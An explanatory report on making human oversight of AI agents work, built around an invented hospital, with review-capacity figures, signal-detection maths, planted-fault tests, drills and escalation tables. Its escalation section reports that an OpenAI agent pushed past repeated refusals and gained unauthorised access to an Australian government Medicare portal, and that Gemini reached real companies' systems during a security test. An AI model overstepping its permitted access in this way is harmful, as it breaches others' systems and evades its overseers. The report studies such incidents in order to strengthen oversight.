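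Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic sees this as better-targeted supervision. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interruptions partly support this view. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. Anthropic therefore advises against requiring people to approve every action.

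The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. With more auto-approval, more actions run without anyone checking them first, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. Some interruptions also happen for reasons other than supervision. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless.

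The data can't decide between these readings for several reasons:

- A new user who dislikes an action can refuse permission, whereas a user with auto-approval has to interrupt. Without the number of refusals, nobody can tell whether experienced users intervene more often overall or just in a different way.
- Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges.
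- The default settings push new users towards approving each action, so some of the change may only show people adjusting the software to their taste.
- The comparison of auto-approval covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by mid-February, they needed about five a day, so they were unusually heavy users and may have differed from the others from the start.

Above all, the records don't show how many harmful actions each group missed. An experiment with hidden defects could measure that. The number of interventions is a poor substitute, because it falls both when people stop paying attention and when the agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

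These sessions mostly involved software, which people can test and compare before release. Anthropic expects that supervision may change more slowly, or differently, in fields such as brain imaging, where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

### More changes than people can review

Even an attentive reviewer has limited time. Suppose someone at the hospital has three hours a day for review and needs 20 minutes per change, which is enough time for nine changes a day. If the agent produces 18 a day, either half of them wait or the reviewer spends only ten minutes on each. Waiting soon becomes impractical. After 20 working days, 180 changes are in the queue, and a new one has to wait another 20 working days.

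*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of changes merged per engineer within a year. The study covered 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI.

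The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical change also became longer, from 35 lines to 61. The company coped mainly by automating review:

| Share of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| Software reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

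Percentages understate this shift, because for every 100 changes made in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number that received a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people did more substantive reviewing in total. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. A comment is only a rough sign of careful reading, since a reviewer can read closely and have nothing to say.

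He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. They would also miss a fault like the thin bleeds, which nobody at the hospital would know to reverse. The study covers one company that was keen on AI and put no limit on spending for the tools, so it doesn't show what review would look like elsewhere.

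Companies that develop AI have the same problem. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company concedes that lines of code exaggerate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to review the additional code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

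### Comparing the remedies

The hospital could ask for smaller changes, use risk to choose which ones to review, automate some of the review, or slow the agent down. To compare the effects using invented figures, suppose a tenth of the 18 daily changes contain a serious fault, which makes 1.8 faults a day. A 20-minute review finds 60% of faults, and a ten-minute review finds 40%. The six changes rated riskiest contain three quarters of the faults.

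| Use of the three hours | Faults found per day | Faults missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Review nine changes at random, 20 minutes each, and accept the rest unread | 0.54 | 1.26 |
| Review all 18, ten minutes each | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| Review the six riskiest and three others at random, 20 minutes each, and accept the rest unread | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Limit the agent to nine changes and review each for 20 minutes | 0.54 | 0.36 |

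Reviewing every change hurriedly catches more faults here than reviewing half of them carefully, because halving the time per review reduces the detection rate by only a third. If it reduced the rate by more than half, the careful reviews would catch more. A team can measure the reduction by having people review old changes with known faults at both speeds.

#### Smaller changes

Interview participants preferred small tasks because each affected fewer files and could be tested separately. Splitting a change in two saves review time only if each half takes less than half as long to understand, which is plausible but not certain. A reviewer who sees only the parts may also miss a fault in how they fit together, so the hospital should still have someone review the whole change before release.

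#### Sampling by risk

Choosing changes by risk finds the most faults in the example, but the result depends on how accurate the risk rating is. If the six "riskiest" changes contained no more faults than any other six, the reviewer would find 0.54 faults a day, the same as by choosing at random. The team can use the three randomly chosen changes to check the rating. If those changes are often faulty, the rating is wrong.

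Some developers already use AI for the rating. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 25% used it to decide which parts of a change deserved attention, and 13% used it to choose between changes. The hospital can instead start with a simple rule that treats any change to the data, labels, tests or scoring program as risky, because a fault there can distort every later result.

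#### Automated review

Software can read every change within minutes without tiring. Developers commonly use it alongside their own judgement. In the same survey, 79% used AI to understand changes or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments that a person then checked, and 13% to 23% let it comment by itself.

Anthropic estimated that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Those bugs had all passed the checks in place at the time, so the estimate suggests how much automated review can add to existing checks, but not what would happen if it replaced people. The company didn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

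How much an automated reviewer adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the human reviewer. Suppose it finds a third of the faults in the example before someone spends ten minutes reviewing each change. If the two find faults independently, together they miss 0.72 faults a day, instead of the 1.08 the person would miss alone. If the software finds only faults that the person would have found anyway, they still miss 1.08.

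The writer and reviewer of code are likely to miss the same errors when they are the same language model or follow the same incomplete instructions. The hospital could use another company's model for the review, but if both models rely on labelling rules that leave out thin bleeds, the neuroradiologist still has to check raw scans.

Automatic approval of single actions has similar limits. The programmer Simon Willison considers it better than constant requests for permission, but notes that Claude Code's automatic mode would still have allowed the action 11% of the time in the cases he discusses. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

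#### Slowing the system

Limiting the agent to what people can review is the safest option in the table, but it halves the output. The simplest way to do this is to cap the queue so that the agent stops proposing changes when nine are waiting. The cap also keeps the reviewer from feeling rushed by a backlog.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that a team should continue only with work it understands. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the way a model learns, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Someone on the team would have to understand each important aspect, though no single person would have to understand them all. If nobody understood one of these aspects, the work and any release that depended on it would stop until someone did. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything.

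Auditing only a sample would limit the work, and people who expect an audit might take more care. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. Their own analysis of leading open-source AI projects found that the code had grown while people wrote fewer review comments per line. This shows that review is under strain, but not that the audits would work.

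The hospital doesn't need to slow the agent's nightly experiments, because no candidate reaches users before a final review, as with Meta's MLE Agents. It should cap the number of changes to the data, labels, tests and scoring program, since people need to read every change. If there are regularly more than nine a day, the lead developer needs either a second reviewer or fewer changes from the agent.

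### Escalation when the problem lies outside the team

Reviewers sometimes find a problem they can't resolve themselves because it affects another organisation. For example, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on Australian health spending during an internal evaluation when it gained unauthorised access to files on a government portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing its models' behaviour, according to The Geek's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September.

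The harm appears to have been limited. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage. But the agency didn't hear of the access for 84 days. OpenAI discovered it sometime in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, and took another 10 to 40 days to report it.

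Faster detection could have saved the most time. The portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests, according to Albanese's account in bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Software can watch for repeated refusals, both where the agent runs and at the site it is trying to use. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation would also examine why the government's systems hadn't detected the hack.

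OpenAI's choice of email address may also have caused a delay. The company sent its message to the agency's public address rather than a security contact, according to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays in Canberra. Albanese announced the breach about two weeks after the message arrived.

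A company can tell a government about a suspected intrusion while some facts are still uncertain, and say which ones. The government can then start saving its own records while the company investigates. Dünya reports that early statements also mentioned activity on three other Australian public sites, which later checks found to be normal. A company may reasonably want to establish the facts before alarming a government, but correcting a false alarm about three websites does less harm than losing evidence of a real intrusion.

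Responsibilities are even easier to overlook when two organisations share a test. bzh.life also reports that in May 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Google's Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies. Developers often hire contractors to build or run such tests. If each assumes the other has made sure that the test environment is sealed off, a mistake in the settings can go unnoticed. The contract should name one person who confirms before each run that the environment is sealed off, and a contact on each side who can stop the test without asking the other side.

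The hospital could adopt these escalation rules:

| What someone notices | First action | Who must hear of it, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has made five refused requests for the same file or website | The software pauses the run | Lead developer, at once |
| The agent has reached data or a system it had no permission to use | The lead developer stops all runs and saves the logs | Clinical safety officer and compliance officer within an hour; the owner of the data or system within a day, even if facts are missing |
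| A contractor's test environment has a connection to a live system | Whoever notices it stops the test | The named contacts at both organisations, within an hour |
| A fault may have delayed a patient's treatment | The clinical safety officer withdraws the tool | The patient's doctor at once; the medical director the same day |

The time limits start when someone first suspects a problem, because otherwise an investigation could postpone them indefinitely. An unanswered email doesn't count as telling someone, so if the named contact hasn't replied within the limit, the sender phones the deputy.

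## Testing whether human oversight works

Oversight can fail to protect people even when it has clear roles, working stop buttons and escalation deadlines. The hospital's overseers could follow every rule and still miss most of the bleed detector's errors. Their presence could even do harm, if management accepts a weak tool because a radiologist will check its results.

### The case against requiring an overseer

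Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments require human oversight without showing that it works. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies, and found that they rarely cite evidence that people can do what the policies ask of them. Most of the research he reviews suggests that they can't. People accept wrong advice from software, and when they overrule it, they often do so in the wrong cases. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

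If oversight doesn't work, requiring it can make matters worse. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, at sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores, so it relied on judges to use their discretion and required warnings to accompany each score. Green argues that judges often use this discretion in punitive and racially biased ways. He sees little evidence that a judge's oversight justifies using software the court wouldn't otherwise allow. He adds that such rules shift blame from the people who chose the software to the person overseeing it, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

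Green wants a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and get public approval before starting. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

His evidence covers people who judge individual predictions as the software makes them, like the radiologist on duty, but not a safety officer who looks for patterns over several weeks. Some of it is positive, such as an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

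Gaube and colleagues in effect reply by treating oversight as one safeguard among several and judging it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Oversight can do this in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, people take over when the system fails, as when the hospital's radiologists go back to reading scans in order of arrival. In error detection, people notice a wrong output and decide whether to override it. In synergy, people and the system together do better than either would alone.

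The two positions overlap. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and both sides imply that an overseer's value has to be measured. Green is probably right that this should happen before a system is adopted, because an organisation that already depends on the system has reasons not to test its oversight rigorously. The EU AI Act doesn't say what share of errors overseers must catch.

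### When people and AI do better together

Synergy is the hardest of the three to achieve. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is usually considered small.

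The average includes both gains and losses. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI classified 73% of bird pictures correctly, people 81%, and the two together 90%. In the same design with fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the software, but they didn't test this explanation.

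These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the experiments predate today's agents. Newer studies have tended to test whether people catch agents' errors, and participants in the trace studies described earlier missed many. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found that people repaired 28 of 71 hidden defects in an agent's code. The agent alone would have left all 71, so the people helped, but they still accepted most of the faulty code. The experiment had no group that worked without the agent, so it can't show whether there was synergy.

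If the older pattern still holds, a person's corrections will do more harm than good in a growing number of tasks as AI improves. Overseers would still be useful, because average accuracy counts every error equally, and a missed bleed is far worse than an unnecessary second look. How people and AI share the work may also be part of the problem. In over 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task into parts beforehand, too few to show whether that works better. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average. Sterz and colleagues mention another arrangement that has raised accuracy in certain tasks, in which the software proposes a short list that very probably contains the right answer and the person has to choose from it.

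### Monitoring as signal detection

An overseer who challenges everything catches every error, so a catch rate means little without a count of false alarms. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring, separates how well someone can distinguish errors from correct outputs and how readily they raise the alarm.

Suppose a reviewer takes a quick look at 1,000 scans that the bleed detector has rated clear. In 20 of them, the verdict is wrong and there is a bleed. The reviewer challenges 80% of the wrong verdicts and 10% of the correct ones:

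- 16 of the 20 errors caught, and 4 missed
- 98 of the 980 correct verdicts challenged
- 114 challenges in total, of which 16, or 14%, are justified.

This reviewer is wrong in six challenges out of seven but may still be doing the job well. Most of the challenges are unjustified mainly because the tool's errors are rare. If the tool improved to only five wrong verdicts in 1,000, the same reviewer would catch four errors and raise about 100 false alarms, so only one challenge in 26 would be justified. The hospital should tell reviewers in advance that even good reviewers raise many false alarms when errors are rare, or they may take the false alarms as a sign to stop challenging.

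The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct verdicts challenged)

The theory assumes that each scan makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and that wrong verdicts make the reviewer more suspicious on average. Suspicion follows one bell curve for right verdicts and another for wrong ones, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Here z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.1. A reviewer who couldn't tell right verdicts from wrong ones would score 0.

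The reviewer also has a threshold, the level of suspicion at which they challenge a verdict. A stricter reviewer has a lower threshold than a laxer one, but both can have the same d′. The last row of the table shows a reviewer with a higher d′, perhaps because the display also shows the patient's earlier scans.

| Reviewer | d′ | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct verdicts challenged, of 980 | Challenges that are justified |
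|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laxer | 2.1 | 11 | 20 | 35% |
| As in the example | 2.1 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Stricter | 2.1 | 19 | 294 | 6% |
| Better informed | 3.0 | 16 | 15 | 51% |

Moving from the laxer reviewer to the one in the example adds about 14 false alarms for each extra bleed found, and moving on to the stricter one adds nearly 70. At five minutes per challenge, 70 false alarms take more than five hours to read. The hospital may well accept that for a bleed, but not for a note that is a sentence too long. The product owner and the safety officer should set this threshold together instead of leaving it to each reviewer's temperament. Better information avoids much of the trade-off. The reviewer in the last row, who has that information, catches as many errors as the one in the example with about a sixth of the false alarms.

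The hospital's response to a challenge matters just as much. In this example, 98% of the tool's verdicts are correct. If the hospital reversed every verdict that the reviewer challenged, it would correct 16 errors and create 98 new ones, and accuracy would fall to about 90%. A person can make a good system worse in this way, as in many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. If each challenge instead led to a full reading that was right 95% of the time, wrong verdicts would fall from 20 to about ten.

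A single d′ can also be misleading because it combines different kinds of errors. The 16 errors caught might all involve larger bleeds, and the four missed might all involve thin ones. The reviewer would then be unable to detect thin bleeds, even with a high overall d′.

### A test with planted faults

The hospital can't calculate any of this from daily work, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed. It can find out by planting errors it already knows about.

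Someone who won't take the test should choose the faults, starting with past incidents and near misses. For the scan reviewer, these could be archived scans that the tool rated clear but where a later scan or operation confirmed a bleed. The hospital shouldn't rely on the original labels as the correct answers, because annotators can agree and still be wrong. For the lead developer, who reviews the agent's changes, the faults could be an alarm threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.05, a step that deletes follow-up scans, and a scoring program that accepts a mark on the wrong side of the head. An expert with plenty of time should first confirm that each fault can be found from the information the reviewer normally sees.

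Testers then have to hide the faults among ordinary work at a believable rate. If half the items are faulty, reviewers will soon suspect a test and look harder than usual. Twenty faults among a thousand items, spread over a few months and including some night shifts, would be more realistic. The staff should know that tests take place, but not when.

A planted fault must never affect a patient. The hospital shouldn't put a fake emergency in the live reading list, because it would take a radiologist away from a real one. The hospital can instead use archived scans in the regular review sessions and a separate copy of the code for the agent's changes. A coordinator keeps the list of faults and removes any that a reviewer lets through.

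For each fault, the coordinator records whether the reviewer challenged the item, named the right problem and got it corrected, and how long this took. The coordinator also counts challenges to ordinary items, after checking that these contain no real faults. The time spent on reviews helps show whether the test resembles normal work. If the lead developer spends 20 minutes on each change during the test month and five in other months, the test measures more careful reviewing than the hospital usually gets.

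#### How much a small test can show

Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted faults. The observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92% (a 95% confidence interval). Among 20 real errors, the reviewer would miss about eight at the low end of that range and fewer than two at the high end. If the reviewer caught 80 of 100 planted faults, the range would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

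Even a reviewer who caught all 20 faults in a test could have a true miss rate of up to about 14%. Small tests are also unreliable for comparing two arrangements. If reviewers caught 16 of 20 faults with the old display and 18 of 20 with a new one, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A small test can still reveal serious weaknesses. If the reviewer misses all five thin bleeds among the planted faults, the hospital can act without waiting for a narrower confidence interval. It can combine results from several rounds to narrow the interval, as long as the reviewers, the display and the types of fault stay roughly the same.

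### Why activity and confidence are poor substitutes

Planting faults takes effort, so organisations may prefer to count reviews or ask people how carefully they checked. Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well these measures match actual performance. Each of their 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the remaining two. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

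In one task, the program had to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the total wasn't zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguished three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think they were, behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check the work, and effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect. The table covers the 71 silent-defect tasks that had a usable result.

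| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects by other means, which makes 28 of 71, or 39%.

Most participants were active, so activity didn't reveal who had missed the defect. They did extra checking in 92% of the tasks, but often only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five tasks they produced evidence of the defect without realising what it meant. The amount of typing and mouse movement didn't distinguish success from failure either. Participants who fixed the defect spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that rated reviewers by their clicks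 could therefore favour those who miss defects.

Participants' confidence was no better at showing whether they had repaired a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unrepaired defect, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who repaired one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.9 points more thorough on the one they repaired. Time was a clearer sign, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they repaired and 5.8 on the rest. But requiring a minimum review time wouldn't necessarily help, because people can let the time pass without thinking about the program.

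Practice with feedback may help. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they repaired rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They recognised the defect more often, although they didn't check more often. One participant said the results had made them expect a trap, so some of the gain may come from suspicion. The alertness that follows a visible failure may also fade quickly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is weak evidence at best.

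The average catch rate shouldn't be taken as typical, because the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, and a different choice of defects could have produced a very different average. The tasks were short, and at least one participant put in less effort because little seemed to be at stake. The measure of effective oversight counts only repairs, so it can't distinguish whether the successful participants were more perceptive or just more suspicious. The hospital can avoid this ambiguity by counting false alarms too, and it should report its results separately for each type of fault.

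### Drills for stopping, undoing and escalating

Noticing a fault helps only if somebody can then act on it. A drill tests this by timing the whole process, including delays such as a forgotten password or an unanswered phone call. The limits below are starting values for the invented hospital.

| Drill | How it starts | When the clock stops | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | The lead developer hears in the evening that it is using unapproved scans | The cluster shows no running or queued jobs | 10 minutes |
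| Withdraw the detector | The deputy safety officer gets a call at night about two missed bleeds | The reading list is back in order of arrival | 15 minutes |
| Undo a release | The safety officer reports a fault in last week's version | The previous version is running, and a radiologist has the list of unread scans that the faulty one ranked low | 1 hour |
| Escalate | A mock report says that the agent has reached another hospital's server | Someone with authority at the other hospital confirms that they have the report | 1 day |

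Deputies should take part in drills, and the staff shouldn't know the exact time, because a drill in which the lead developer stops the agent from his own desk during normal working hours proves little. The hospital should use a test copy to practise withdrawing the detector and undoing a release, so that real patients keep their place in the list. It should agree the escalation drill with the other hospital beforehand and mark every message as an exercise. Such a drill could reveal problems in advance, such as the one in 2026 when OpenAI sent a message to an Australian agency's public address.

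The coordinator should record how long each step of a withdrawal took. If it took 40 minutes and the deputy spent 35 of them looking for someone with the right password, more training in reading scans won't make the next withdrawal faster.

### The oversight gap

A planted-fault test assesses one oversight arrangement at one time, but the amount of work to oversee keeps growing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track whether oversight keeps up at companies that use AI to develop AI. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. It also distinguishes the oversight people carry out from oversight capacity, meaning the understanding, staff and tools that would make oversight possible.

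Suppose a team's agents produce work that needs 30 hours of review a week. The reviewers could provide 20 hours but provide only 12, because other work comes first. The team can close eight hours of this 18-hour gap by protecting the reviewers' time, but closing the other ten requires more people, better tools or fewer changes. Real oversight also depends on whether the reviewers understand the work, which hours don't measure. People will disagree about how much review the work needs, so Chan and colleagues concentrate on whether the need is rising or falling.

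Automation can move the gap in either direction. It can free researchers for review, leave detailed logs and provide tools that help with checking. It can also produce more work than people can follow, reduce the number of people who understand the code and raise the stakes of each decision. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures to find out which effects dominate. Four of them bear most directly on everyday oversight:

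| Measure | What the company records | Main weakness | What an outsider with access could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | For each large training run or release, what the AI contributed and who checked it | Staff may understate the AI's role | That a record exists for every major decision, but hardly how much the AI influenced it |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on review and on other work, according to tracking software | Hours don't show attention, and tracking raises privacy concerns | Whether the software sorts a sample of activities correctly |
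| Retrospective checks | Defects in a random sample of AI-produced work, their severity, when people found them and what review the work had received | Nobody counts defects that nobody finds | The defects in a sample that the outsider chooses and re-examines |
| Permission lists | Which actions the AI may take, and what approval each one needs | Practice may differ from the list | Whether the system's account can carry out a forbidden action |

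The measures are more informative together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions and retrospective checks also find more defects, the company has good reason to worry. If people spend fewer hours on review and the number of defects found stays the same, the agents may have improved, or the checks may be missing more defects.

The retrospective checks come closest to measuring the gap itself, but Chan and colleagues consider them the most laborious of the four. Chan and colleagues also propose a more elaborate planted-fault test, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments in a sealed environment and counts how often its oversight detects the sabotage. The test can show whether the company would catch deliberate sabotage, but not how likely its systems are to attempt it.

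An outsider without access can verify almost none of this. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent groups could estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources, but those estimates would reveal little about the quality of review. An outsider with access can verify the permission list most easily, by trying a forbidden action in a safe environment. The retrospective checks are the next easiest to verify, provided that the outsider draws the sample. Such information may reveal a company's strategy or security weaknesses, and Chan and colleagues accept that some of it should go only to auditors or governments. Readers of a report based on confidential evidence then have to trust the auditor, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

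Published systems are often hard to check too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research, most of them in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. A seed fixes a program's random choices. Without either, an outsider can read the code but may be unable to establish how the system reached a particular result.

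### A checklist for judging an arrangement

The questions below are for someone who has to approve or inspect an oversight arrangement. The last column lists answers that sound reassuring but don't settle the question.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm would the system do if the overseers caught nothing? | Test results for the system alone, including the groups it serves worst | "A person makes the final decision" |
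| What should oversight prevent, and how often? | A target for each serious type of fault | "Oversight ensures safety" |
| Can the overseers see the faults? | Someone finds a past fault using only the normal display | A dashboard with many figures |
| How many faults do they catch? | Planted faults caught and missed, by type, with the uncertainty | Approval counts, or staff who feel confident |
| Can they keep up? | False alarms, hours of review needed and hours spent, for the past month | A named overseer with a full-time job elsewhere |
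| What happens when they object? | The last ten objections and what became of each | A form for raising concerns |
| Can they stop the system and undo its effects? | Times from the latest unannounced drill, including one led by a deputy | A stop button that nobody has pressed |
| Do the system's permissions match the policy? | A record of a forbidden action that failed when someone tried it | The policy document |
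| Could an outsider check these answers? | Logs, and a sample that the outsider chose | A summary by the team that runs the system |
| When will the answers be out of date? | A date for the next test, and an earlier one if the model, the display or the staff change | A single test before launch |

An inspector should start with the first question because the answer determines when the organisation needs the rest of the evidence. If the system would do little harm without overseers, the organisation can begin using it and test them during the first months. If it would be dangerous without them, the organisation needs the planted-fault and drill results before using it. The hospital could collect these results by letting the detector score every scan for two months while keeping the reading list in order of arrival. Reviewers would practise checking its output, and no patient would wait longer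 because of a mistake.
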